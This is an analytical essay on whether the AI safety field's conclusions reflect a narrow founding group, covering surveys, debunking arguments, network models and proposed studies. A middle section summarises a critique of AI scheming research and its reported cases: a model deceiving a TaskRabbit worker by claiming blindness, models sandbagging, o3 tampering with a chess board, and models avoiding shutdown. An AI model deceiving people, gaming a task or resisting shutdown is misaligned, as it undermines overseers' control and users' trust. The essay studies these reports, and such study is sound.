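In the survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10% for the chance of extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who took theirs in North America or Europe. This suggests that worry about extinction is not limited to people close to an Anglo-American movement. The evidence is slight, because the regions had the same median on a similar question and all the respondents had published at the same international venues.

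Governments in Asia came to the subject later still. Japan, Singapore, South Korea and India set up AI safety institutes or gave existing bodies that role after Britain created the first one in 2023, so they imported the institutional model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has contributors from all four countries and from China, alongside Western safety groups. It covers loss of control, though it calls the assessment of that risk "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". Bengio, Russell and Max Tegmark helped organise the first edition in 2025, so Asian contributors' support for this agenda is not evidence that they reached the founders' ideas independently.

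Singapore's and India's differences from the field's founders are more informative than their similarities, because contact with Western groups would tend to remove differences. In late 2024 Singapore's government invited people from nine Asian countries to attack language models and look for cultural bias, partly in their own languages. India's AI safety institute has funded work on reducing bias, detecting deepfakes and protecting privacy. Officials in both countries knew about the risk of extinction and still gave early attention to harms that their own citizens might soon encounter.

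## Does a narrow origin make the field's conclusions less reliable?

A belief can be true even if people came to it in an odd way. The chemist August Kekulé said that benzene's ring structure came to him in a dream of a snake seizing its own tail, but chemists accept the structure because it explains how benzene behaves. Rejecting a claim only because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Gebru and Torres would commit it if they offered their genealogy of the field's values as proof that those values are wrong. But people sometimes have reason to doubt a belief once they learn how they acquired it.

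### Believing something because of where you studied

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, mostly because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths, while those from Harvard tended to reject it. ("All bachelors are unmarried" is analytic because the meanings of the words make it true, while "Most bachelors are under 40" is synthetic because its truth depends on how old bachelors actually are.) Both groups knew the same arguments, so Cohen apparently accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, which is no reason to think it sound.

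The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that people who have good reasons for a belief needn't be troubled to learn that their upbringing led them to it, and can count themselves lucky that it did. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, objects that this reasoning would let people ignore even overwhelming evidence of their own mistakes. Someone who learns that a hypnotist made them believe Portland is the capital of Maine should doubt that belief, even though the hypnosis has no bearing on which city is the capital.

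Roger White argued in 2010 that a discovery like Cohen's matters only because it reveals disagreement among intelligent people with the same evidence. Vavova answers that such a discovery can still be worrying when nobody disagrees, because everyone may have the same bias. This applies particularly to a founder effect, since the people who would have disagreed may never have joined the field.

White also feared that if people had to prove their reliability independently, they would end up doubting everything. Vavova therefore proposes a weaker requirement. People should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken, but not merely because they can't prove they are right. To judge this independently, they have to set aside the disputed belief and the arguments that led them to it.

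In Vavova's main example, you read some data on pet therapy and find it convincing. The experimenters then tell you that half the participants had first watched a video with hidden cues that primed them to read the data that way. You can't argue that you must have been in the other half because pet therapy obviously works. There is a 50% chance that you were primed, so you should become less confident. Cohen is in a similar position if he thinks the two universities train philosophers equally well. He would have less to worry about if he knew that Harvard's professors were far more charismatic, because their students would then be more likely to have followed them uncritically.

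Effective altruists might ask themselves the same question about ethics. In a 2019 survey, 81% of them favoured consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, compared with 23% of academic philosophers in an earlier survey. Perhaps consequentialism is correct and effective altruists are better at seeing that, but they can't assume it is correct in order to show that they are better judges. Unlike Cohen, many of them probably held the view before they joined, because a movement devoted to doing the most good attracts consequentialists. If so, their agreement adds hardly any evidence for consequentialism, since people who joined because they held the view would agree on it whether or not it was correct.

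### When an origin matters

Philosophers call an argument of this kind a debunking argument. *When and Why People Deem Explanations “Debunking”* gives its usual form, following Guy Kahane's 2011 paper: some process led us to a belief that we would hold whether or not it was true, so we should give it up. Suppose you believe that sunlight is extremely dangerous, then learn that you have caught a virus that causes this belief. You have lost your reason for the belief, but sunlight might still be dangerous, and a doctor who doesn't have the virus could look into it.

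This suggests that a belief's origin is a reason to doubt it if that origin would have produced the belief whether or not it was true, and if no one has since checked it independently.

The first condition can be put in terms of probability. When you learn that a member of some group believes a claim, your odds that the claim is true should change as follows:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the member believing it if it is true) / (chance of the member believing it if it is false)

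If the member has a 90% chance of believing the claim whether it is true or false, the member's belief is no evidence for or against it. If the chance is 90% when the claim is true but 30% when it is false, the belief triples the odds that the claim is true, so someone who began at 50% should move to 75%.

Some of the founders' beliefs meet the second condition and others don't. Their prediction that AI systems would disobey and hide it has since come true in real cases, so it now matters much less that a few like-minded people on a mailing list were among the first to make it. Nobody has been able to check whether such systems would eventually escape human control altogether. The founders' ranking of harms can't be tested, so people can only compare it with the judgement of others who came to the question differently, and a narrow field has fewer of them.

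### Does variety help a group find the truth?

People with similar backgrounds tend to make similar mistakes, and similar mistakes don't cancel out. Suppose n people each estimate something, their errors are typically the same size, and r is the correlation between any two people's errors. The average of their estimates is only as accurate as the average of this many fully independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

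| Researchers | Independent estimates they are worth if r = 0.1 | If r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

If the correlation between researchers' errors is 0.5, a field that grows from ten people to a thousand gains almost no accuracy. Nobody has measured this correlation among AI safety researchers, and it surely differs between questions.

Much research aims to find better methods rather than to estimate a number, and in 2007 the philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled this kind of search. In his model, scientists choose between an established method, which everyone knows works half the time, and a new one that is slightly better, though nobody knows it. In each round, every scientist uses the method they currently think is better and shares the results with their neighbours in a network. They then update their beliefs by the rules of probability.

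The scientists settled on one method fastest when everyone shared results with everyone else, but they were also more likely to choose the worse one. An unlucky run of results can persuade them all to drop the better method at once, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. In a ring, where each scientist hears from only two others, unlucky results spread slowly and some scientists keep testing the better method.

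In a simplified medical example, an old treatment cures 50% of patients and a new one cures 55%. A team that tries the new treatment on ten patients will see four or fewer recover about 26% of the time. If five teams all rely on one such trial and drop the treatment after a result that poor, all five will drop it about 26% of the time. If each team relies on its own ten-patient trial, that happens only about 0.1% of the time. The example leaves out the benefit of pooling results, which is why well-connected scientists learn faster.

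Zollman thought something similar had happened in research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 a large study found no bacteria in human stomachs, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the idea in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize for it.

Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor found in 2017 that dense networks do worse mainly on hard problems, where there are few scientists with little data and the methods are almost equally good. Early AI safety research fits at least the first two conditions. But Zollman's model assumes that some scientists favour the better method at the start. If all the founders of a field began with the same method, less contact between them wouldn't help, because none would be testing the alternative.

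The model also gives a reason to worry when a field abandons a line of research. Two leading teams have moved away from trying to reverse-engineer AI models completely. If everyone else follows them and they were wrong, few people will still be doing the work that could reveal the mistake.

Lu Hong and Scott Page studied variety more directly in a 2004 simulation. They placed 2,000 points on a circle and gave each a random value. Each problem-solver had three step lengths, such as 2, 5 and 11. It checked the points that far ahead, moved whenever it found a higher value, and stopped when none of its steps led to one. Hong and Page compared a team of the ten solvers that did best alone with a team of ten random ones. Within each team, the solvers took turns, each starting where the last had stopped. The random team reached higher values on average, by about two on a 100-point scale, because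 the best solvers used similar steps and got stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also published a theorem to explain the result. In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem was close to trivial. It assumes that wherever one solver gets stuck, another in the pool can find an improvement, so a large enough random team will always reach the best point. The team of top performers is in effect made up of copies of one solver, which by assumption sometimes gets stuck. Thompson also thought that the simulation showed the benefits of randomness rather than diversity.

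Patrick Grim, Daniel Singer and colleagues reported in 2019 that Hong and Page's result can reverse when neighbouring solutions have similar values. In Hong and Page's random landscape, a solver that does well on one problem has no particular advantage on the next, so expertise can't develop. On smoother landscapes, ability carries over, and a team of the best individual solvers often beats a diverse one. AI safety presumably has enough regularity for expertise to matter. If so, a historian or a lawyer would improve a team of computer scientists only by finding a way forward where the others are stuck.

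Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, simulated what happens when researchers all take advice from the same source, in this case an AI system. They represent a research strategy as a list of N yes-or-no decisions, with the quality

quality = (1/N) Σ φᵢ

where φᵢ is the contribution of decision i, which also depends on K of the other decisions. If K is zero, a team can improve each decision separately. If K is larger, it can get stuck. Suppose a group that works by mathematical proof and publishes on its own forum scores 0.6. It would score 0.5 if it changed only its method, 0.4 if it changed only where it publishes, and 1 if it changed both. A group that makes one change at a time, and only if the change helps, will never get there. (These numbers are invented.)

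On its own, each simulated team could change only the decisions within its specialty, but it could also copy a more successful neighbour or ask the AI. When the AI gave every team the same advice, it helped only if the problem divided neatly into separate parts and the teams used the advice in moderation. Otherwise the teams converged too early and did worse in the long run. Advice that considered each team's other decisions helped in a much wider range of cases.

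A dominant funder or a standard reading list might affect a field the way the uniform adviser affects these teams. But Fazelpour and colleagues start every team with a random strategy and let it see exactly how good each strategy is. The founders of AI safety began with fairly similar strategies, and nobody could measure how much their work would improve safety. The simulation therefore models how a field loses variety it once had, whereas in a founder effect the variety is missing from the start.

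### Signing apes and scheming AIs

Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute have criticised one part of the field on similar grounds. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) examines research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that people don't want it to have. The paper compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

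Those attempts seemed to go well at first. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". But her trainers had raised her like a child, and researchers mostly recorded the most impressive signs without asking how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and his trainers. The videos showed that the trainers had unknowingly prompted Nim, and that his 16-sign "sentence" was a jumbled, repetitive demand for an orange. The funding disappeared after Terrace published his results.

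Summerfield and colleagues also argue that researchers who study AI scheming rely too much on anecdotes, often lack hypotheses and control conditions, have no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and overinterpret their results. They offer more ordinary explanations for several well-known findings.

| Finding | Objection |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind | A researcher suggested the website and did the browsing |
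| Models gave wrong answers to hide dangerous knowledge | The researchers had told or trained them to do so |
| Models cheated at chess | OpenAI's o3 did try to rewrite the board in 74% of games, but the definition of cheating also covered unexpected moves, which might just be bad ones |
| Models avoided being shut down | They had contradictory instructions, and might waver in the same way between two desserts |

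Summerfield and colleagues also warn of groupthink. A small, overlapping set of authors wrote most of the papers, and these authors belong to "a tight-knit community" that has long argued that superhuman AI may be near. People who are sincerely worried may be quick to read scheming into an ambiguous result. As far as Summerfield and colleagues could tell, none of the main studies had been through peer review. But they didn't test whether outsiders would read the same results differently, and early research on any subject tends to be rough. Their evidence that the methods are weak is therefore much stronger than their evidence that close ties are the cause.

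A researcher who had worked on four of the criticised papers welcomed the criticism and accepted much of it. The researcher agreed that controls are essential for measuring how often a model would misbehave on its own, but thought they matter less when the aim is to find any failure. If a developer claims that its model always follows the rules, one counterexample refutes the claim, however contrived the scenario.

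This researcher firmly rejected the complaint about words such as "pretend" and "want". Summerfield and colleagues had compared a model to an actor, arguing that playing a villain reveals nothing about what the actor wants. The researcher replied that users mostly deal with the character, so the character's apparent beliefs and wishes are what matter for safety. Another participant in the discussion added that nobody can define deception without mentioning what the deceiver believes.

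Later researchers have taken up some of the criticisms. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) says the field's limitations include a lack of hypotheses and confusion between what models can do and what they tend to do. The paper, which uses public information to look for incidents outside the laboratory, still concludes that the behaviour looks concerning. In these replies, insiders conceded a good deal to outsiders within a short time, which doesn't fit very well with the idea that the field is a closed group.

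The real attacks and cover-ups that Anthropic has reported make it unlikely that scheming will turn out like ape language, where there was almost nothing to find, but they don't make the earlier experiments any better. A community can be right about a danger and still misjudge how common it is, which developers need to know to decide how to respond.

### Proposals to widen the field

Peer review by outsiders is the most familiar independent check. Around the end of 2022, a doctoral student in AI safety at FHI argued that LessWrong comments and votes can't replace it, because the commenters share many of the author's assumptions and can't block publication. In the student's account, a blog post persuades people that a claim is worth looking into, others hear about it so often that they find it plausible, and researchers soon build on it although nobody has defended it rigorously.

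The student's example was the claim that an advanced AI trained to imitate people would probably kill everyone. Peer-reviewed work had argued this about systems that learn from rewards, but not about systems that imitate people. The student had published some of that work, so academic reviewers evidently don't dismiss the whole subject.

Review inside AI companies is a poor substitute for outside review. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely checked research papers before publication, and that most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look. Another former researcher there said the bar was much lower for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides.

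In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposes a code of eight principles for safety research, including independent verification. To see how far researchers are from following it, he checked ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main result. Because the sample is so small, the true share of alignment papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28%.

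Navaie coded the papers alone, and a new paper is unlikely to cite a replication because nobody has had time to do one. He also gives no figure for ordinary machine learning papers. In a separate test, raters applied the code to eight papers and agreed well beyond chance (0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). This is evidence that people can use the code consistently, but nobody has tested whether it makes research more reliable.

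Another proposal is to have safety and ethics researchers argue in an organised way. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe four ways the two groups deal with each other now: they attack each other, avoid the subject, share conferences while talking past each other, or practise "critical bridging". Critical bridging includes debates, workshops in which each side looks for faults in the other's work, and joint attempts to break AI systems. It doesn't require anyone to give up a disagreement about values.

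Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,770 ethics papers and found that researchers in both groups worry about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance, so they would have shared problems to work on. Because the comparison covers only what people write about, it doesn't show whether organised debate would change minds or improve research.

Recruiting from other disciplines may achieve little if people already in the field discount what newcomers know. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Most agreed that studies of people are valuable, but technical researchers tended to value them less than others did and to work across disciplines less often. The sample came mainly from a conference that brings the disciplines together, so technical researchers elsewhere may be even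 less interested.

Bo and colleagues also describe how, without such studies, researchers spent years building tools to explain AI decisions because they assumed explanations help people use AI well. Experiments with users then found that explanations can make people rely on the AI too much. Someone trained in psychology might have suggested those experiments earlier.

The best evidence that outsiders improve a field comes from biomedicine, where newcomers wrote unusually influential papers after a star scientist died. *Lessons from a Chimp* is a small example in AI safety. It compares research on AI scheming with earlier attempts to teach apes language, including the chimpanzee Nim. Its first author, Christopher Summerfield, is a cognitive neuroscientist, and psychologists are more likely than computer scientists to know about Nim.

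The main argument against widening the field quickly is that it would dilute shared standards. Effective altruists have long worried that a simplified version of their ideas, or less committed people, could take over. A team that has to keep debating its basic assumptions gets little done. Newcomers also need time with experienced people to learn what good work looks like. If 100 experienced researchers can each train two newcomers a year and 500 arrive in one year, the other 300 will have to learn from one another.

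This argument is stronger for standards of evidence than for opinions. A field needs its members to report failures and run controls, but they can disagree about when superhuman AI will arrive. People who recruit for "alignment" with their values can easily confuse shared opinions with good standards. They may then admit careless researchers who share their views and turn away careful ones who don't, which lowers standards without adding any variety of opinion.

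Dilution also depends on where the newcomers come from. *Epistemic Norms* argues that machine learning researchers usually care about average performance, whereas safety depends on the worst cases. A system that works 99.9% of the time still fails a thousand times a day if people use it a million times a day. A rush of recruits from machine learning could therefore make the field less demanding. Recruiting aircraft engineers might have the opposite effect, because they aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. However, they would lack the long accident records that let them estimate that rate for aircraft.

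## What evidence would show that a founder effect is at work?

AI safety began only once, so researchers cannot repeat its founding the way biologists can put pairs of lizards on seven islands and return a year later to see the results. They have to look for patterns that a founder effect would leave behind and other explanations would not. The main alternatives are that evidence favoured the founders' views, that employers and conferences reward those views, and that people already held them before joining the field.

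### Four predictions

| Pattern | Founder effect | Evidence favours the view | Jobs and conferences reward it | People held it before joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' traits that are unrelated to AI stay common too | Yes | No | No | Only if those traits go with an interest in AI |
| People with the same training and evidence differ by how they entered | Yes | No | Only if their jobs differ | Yes |
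| Groups with different founders stay different | Yes | No | Only if their incentives differ | Only if they attract different people |
| Views become more varied when outsiders arrive | Yes | Briefly at most | No | Only if new kinds of people join |

The first row describes the most useful evidence. Someone might conclude from evidence about AI that it is dangerous, but that evidence gives them no reason to take only one box in Newcomb's problem. If safety researchers prefer one box and use the founders' vocabulary far more often than other people with the same degrees, they probably picked up both along with the field's other ideas, much as condors inherited extra tail feathers. A liking for abstract thought would prove little, because the subject attracts people who have it.

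Self-selection is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. It can produce all four patterns, and researchers can distinguish it from a founder effect only if they know what people believed before they joined the field. The two can also overlap, because founders' reputations influence who is attracted to a field.

### Why one missing view proves little

A null model is a calculation of what researchers would see if the process they are looking for did not exist. Suppose that twelve founders are a random draw from a parent population in which 5% hold a certain view. Each founder has a 95% chance of not holding it, so the chance that none holds it is 0.95¹², or 54%. If the parent population has 20 unrelated views, each held by 5%, twelve random founders will lack about 11 of them on average. A critic who looks for a view the founders lacked will therefore almost certainly find one.

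Chance becomes a worse explanation as the field grows. This table gives the probability that nobody in the field holds the view:

| People in the field | If people join at random | If holders are a tenth as likely to join |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 54% | 94% |
| 50 | 8% | 77% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 59% |
| 600 | about 0% | 4% |

AI safety organisations had about 600 technical researchers in 2025. If none of them held the view, something would have to be keeping out people who hold it or changing their minds. Even if such people were only a tenth as likely as others to join, there would probably still be some among the 600.

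A founder effect predicts that a subject rare at the start will stay rare as the field grows, and one observed trend fits this. In Silva and Oduro's sample, 11% of safety papers have at least one sentence that mentions AI harming people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. The safety share was 10.6% in 2020–2022 and 11.3% in 2023–2025, although the number of papers rose from 160 to 2,022. But Silva and Oduro's definitions put most work on discrimination and privacy under ethics, which would keep the safety share low in any year.

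A shrinking gap can also be informative. Suppose two surveys three years apart show that the gap between the field and outsiders on some view fell from 40 percentage points to 30, while the field grew by 26% a year and so doubled in size. If newcomers had resembled outsiders, the gap would have halved to 20 points. For a fall to 30, the earlier dilution formula gives c, the share of newcomers who match current members, as about 56%. If c were close to zero, the founders' view could not last long in a growing field. Nobody has yet surveyed comparable samples of the field twice.

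### Copying or selection?

Another null model assumes that, after the founding, people copy one another's ideas regardless of quality. Each idea's share then drifts randomly, but on average it stays the same as at the founding. If evidence or incentives favour an idea, its share should rise more than expected from drift alone.

Bentley (2008), in *Random Drift versus Selection in Academic Vocabulary*, applied this test to the keywords of papers in four fields. In the null model, authors choose N keywords a year, copying most of them at random from earlier papers and inventing the rest. If a rare keyword has a share ν, and V is the variance of that share over time, then

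N × V / ν ≈ 1

A much larger value means the keyword's share changed more than random copying would explain. In a young branch of physics that studies networks, the value for "complex" was 5.85, and the word's share doubled between 2002 and 2006. In the two social science fields, new words kept entering the top five, as random copying predicts. In the two physics fields, new words almost stopped entering the top five, which Bentley took as a sign of selection. But many physics journals make authors choose keywords from a list, which might also keep new words out.

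The same reasoning suggests that chance did not cause the decline of agent foundations, the mathematical theory that MIRI favoured. Given how many safety papers Silva and Oduro found each year, random copying would typically have moved the topic's share by about eight percentage points between 2020 and 2025, but it fell by 17 points, almost to zero. The calculation treats every paper as an independent choice, so it overstates the evidence against chance if a few teams wrote most of the early papers.

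*Random copying in space* (2011) questions whether a good fit to a random-copying model proves random copying, and whether a poor fit proves selection. If people copy only those close to them in a network, for example, the data could depart from the simplest model even though nobody prefers one idea to another.

### A survey by year and route of entry

The most direct study would survey researchers about when and how they entered the field, what they had studied, what they first read about AI risk and what they believe now. It would include questions unrelated to AI, such as Newcomb's problem. It would then compare people with the same training and starting year who came in through LessWrong, a university laboratory or a company. The hypothesis would fail if their route made no difference to their answers, or if the founders' tastes in matters unrelated to AI were no more common in the field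 than among other people with the same degrees.

The field may be too small for a precise answer. The survey would need about 390 people from each route to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60% agreement, and fewer than 100 to have the same chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 70%.

Some data already exist. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* links to raw, anonymised answers, but most of the alignment researchers surveyed were fairly new to the field. The answers to a large 2022 survey of machine learning researchers are also public. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* divided these answers by career stage and found more concern among people with five years' experience or less. Neither survey followed the same people over time.

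Others have asked people more directly how they came to AI safety. *Your specific attitudes towards AI safety* announced a survey, expected to draw about 100 responses, that would compare how people first encountered the subject with the arguments they now found convincing. Another organiser asked 70 people what had convinced them. Such a survey leaves out everyone who read the same arguments and was not convinced.

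How a survey recruits people can distort its findings about how they entered a field. In a 2024 survey of effective altruists, 8.4% had first heard of the movement through Scott Alexander's blog. When the analysts excluded people who had come to the survey through that blog, the figure fell to 4.6%. A survey of safety researchers should therefore draw names from conference papers and staff lists rather than rely on forum readers to volunteer.

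People also misremember what they used to think. A training programme could avoid this by surveying all its applicants before selecting any, and again two years later. Those it narrowly accepted and those it narrowly rejected should be similar at first, so a later difference in their views would probably come from the programme.

### Tracing papers back to founding texts

A researcher could use reference lists to estimate each founding text's share of a later paper's ancestry. Zoos calculate each founder's share of a herd in a similar way, but their records are better because they include every birth. The researcher would choose founding texts such as *Superintelligence* and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, along with older works from control theory, safety engineering and economics. They would then divide each later paper's ancestry equally among the works it cites, and repeat this for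 those works until they reached the chosen texts.

Suppose paper A cites *Concrete Problems* and a control theory textbook, so half of its ancestry comes from each. Paper B cites paper A and *Concrete Problems*. Three-quarters of B's ancestry then comes from *Concrete Problems* and a quarter from the textbook, so B has 1/(0.75² + 0.25²) = 1.6 founder equivalents.

The researcher would calculate the number of founder equivalents for all safety papers in each year, and do the same for a field of similar age and size whose founders were less close-knit. Every field has its classics, so a low number would mean little without this comparison. The hypothesis would fail if founder equivalents rose as quickly in AI safety as in the other field, or if most lines led back to texts that owed nothing to the founders.

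Bentley defined each field as the papers that cited one influential work. That is convenient for studying vocabulary, but in a test for a founder effect it would guarantee the result, because every paper in the field would cite the chosen founding work. The researcher would have to select papers by subject instead.

Citations are also an imperfect sign of influence, because an author may cite Bostrom in the first sentence and take the whole method from someone else. Counting only the works cited in the methods section would help, but it would miss the founders' influence on the choice of problem. Roytburg and Miller used co-authorship instead of citations, partly because citation data are noisy.

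The two largest collections of safety and ethics papers start in 2020, and their compilers have promised to release them. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) covers publications from 1985 to 2019, but it counts ethics and policy as parts of AI safety, so its figures can't simply be added to those from the later collections. Juric and colleagues also warn that much interesting work appears only in preprints, blogs and blog comments. A study that ignored the forums would miss many of the founders' closest intellectual descendants and make the founder effect look weaker than it is.

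Lyu and Costas (2021), in *Studying the characteristics of scientific communities using individual-level bibliometrics*, used the year of an author's first publication as a measure of academic age, which can separate experienced newcomers from beginners. They applied it to research on "big data". In 2012, 262 of the 265 authors were new to the topic, and 107 of those 262 had never published before. Only 43 of the 265 published on big data again within two years.

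In AI safety, this method could show whether an experienced control theorist keeps citing control theory after joining the field. If such newcomers gradually come to cite the same works as everyone else, they are adopting the field's existing ideas. If they keep citing their old sources and others start citing those sources too, they are bringing new ideas into the field.

### Before and after a shock

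The FTX Future Fund collapsed in November 2022, and Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in April 2024. A researcher could compare the topics each had supported with similar topics it had not, before and after it shut down. If the supported topics soon shrank relative to the others, money or the institute's continuing authority had been sustaining them, and the founder-effect explanation would be wrong for those topics. If they didn't shrink, the reason could be a founder effect, but it could also be that they were good topics.

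The Future Fund published many of its grants, and Silva and Oduro's yearly counts cover both the fund's collapse and FHI's closure. But ChatGPT came out in the same month as the collapse, and safety papers in the sample rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024, so the field's general growth could easily hide the effect of losing one funder. The effect of FHI's closure would also be hard to isolate, because the university had stopped it from hiring in 2020 and its researchers moved to other organisations. The study of star scientists could average over 452 deaths, but with only two shocks, researchers would find it hard to rule out coincidence.

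### Communities with different founders

The nearest equivalent to the lizard islands would be several groups that study the same technology but had different founders. Researchers would score the founders' views from early emails, papers and research agendas, then survey current members every few years to see whether the groups still differed in the same ways their founders did.

Geneticists measure such differences with a statistic called F_ST:

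F_ST = (H_T − H_S) / H_T

H_T is the heterozygosity of all the groups combined, and H_S is the average heterozygosity within each group. For opinions, heterozygosity is the chance that two random members disagree. Suppose that two groups are the same size, and that 80% of one and 40% of the other hold a view. The chance of disagreement is 32% in the first group and 48% in the second, so H_S is 0.40. In the combined population, 60% hold the view, so H_T is 0.48. F_ST is therefore (0.48 − 0.40) / 0.48, or about 0.17, so differences between the groups account for about 17% of the variation. F_ST would be 0 if the view were equally common in both groups, and 1 if everyone agreed within each group but the groups disagreed.

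If a founder effect is at work, groups with different founders should still differ on views that neither evidence nor employers favour. F_ST, the share of variation that lies between groups rather than within them, should therefore stay high for those views. The hypothesis would fail if groups that recruited separately came to share those views anyway, or if their employers and governments explained their differences better than their founders did.

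Suitable groups to compare are hard to find. One well-known researcher divides those who worry about existential risk into clusters around MIRI, the campaign group PauseAI, academic machine learning, Anthropic, and the study of social and political problems. Comparing these clusters would avoid many of the differences between, say, California and China, but the clusters have been exchanging people and ideas for years. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* reports on a survey sent to people at OpenAI, FHI, DeepMind, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and Open Philanthropy, with a chart that colours answers by organisation. This could be a starting point, although a single survey can't show whether differences last.

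### Changing the reading list

An experiment could avoid self-selection by randomly assigning what newcomers read. Field tried something similar with AI experts, who each read one of four short texts: an essay by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's older warning about several technologies, Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic forecast of AI progress, or a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. They rated nine statements before and after reading, and none of the texts clearly changed their views.

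That result is weaker than it sounds, because only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text. Comparing just the final answers from two groups of that size would reliably detect only a difference of about one point or more on the five-point scale. The participants were also experts rather than newcomers, they read for less than five minutes, and Field did not measure what they later worked on.

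A better experiment would assign half the discussion groups in an introductory course the founders' standard texts, and the other half equally long and persuasive texts by safety engineers, lawyers and social scientists. At the end of the course and again two years later, assessors would classify the problems each participant had chosen, without knowing which texts that person had read. If the two halves chose the same problems, the reading list would not be passing on the founders' priorities, though hiring or funding still might be.

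The organisers would need about 330 participants, if everyone read alone, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 45% in the share who chose a certain kind of problem. Members of a discussion group influence one another, so the organisers would have to assign each reading list to whole groups, which might raise the number to about 490. A popular course could recruit that many people over a few intakes. A positive result would show that reading lists can pass on priorities, but not how much they have shaped today's field.

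A dispute in February 2026 shows why random assignment matters. In a survey before a meeting of leaders of work on existential risk, 43 of 59 respondents wanted more effort to prevent humans from using AI to seize power. A critic pointed out that widely read memos for the meeting had promoted that cause. An organiser replied that many people had probably answered before reading the memos. If the organisers had randomly assigned people different memos, they could have measured the memos' effect.

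### The hardest things to measure

No study design fully corrects for self-selection, because the most informative people are often the ones who never joined. Programmes have records of applicants they rejected, but nobody has a list of the engineers who read a few forum posts in 2012 and lost interest.

It is also unclear who belongs to the field. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) describes an attempt that spring to map every AI safety organisation for the training programme MATS, which has not yet published the data. One person held senior positions at four organisations. One organisation supports young researchers working on many global problems, and perhaps 10 to 25% of its work concerns AI. The mapper also found one group that documents mental health crises linked to chatbots and another that offers Buddhist insights to AI developers.

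Papers are also hard to classify. Silva and Oduro moved most of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety into other categories, chiefly reliability and general machine learning. A narrow definition of safety based on the founders' concerns will make the field look more like its founders, while a broad one will include people who have never heard of them. Researchers should therefore repeat each analysis with both definitions and distrust any result that appears with only one.

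The third obstacle is the lack of an agreed list of what a broader group of founders would have produced. Without one, critics can call anything missing from the field a founder effect, and defenders can call it irrelevant. Specialists from other disciplines could still write a list, but by 2026 they would all have heard the founders' arguments, which could influence what they include.

Older textbooks offer a partial way round this. Researchers could take the main ideas from pre-2000 textbooks on safety engineering, law, economics and the sociology of organisations, and count how often safety papers have used them each year since. Before counting, they would have to publish the list and say what results would prove them wrong. Silva and Oduro said what would prove each of their three main expectations wrong, and *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* has a registered plan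 for a study larger than its ten-paper pilot. Specialists would also have to mark in advance which ideas could apply to AI, since some, such as metal fatigue, do not apply to language models.
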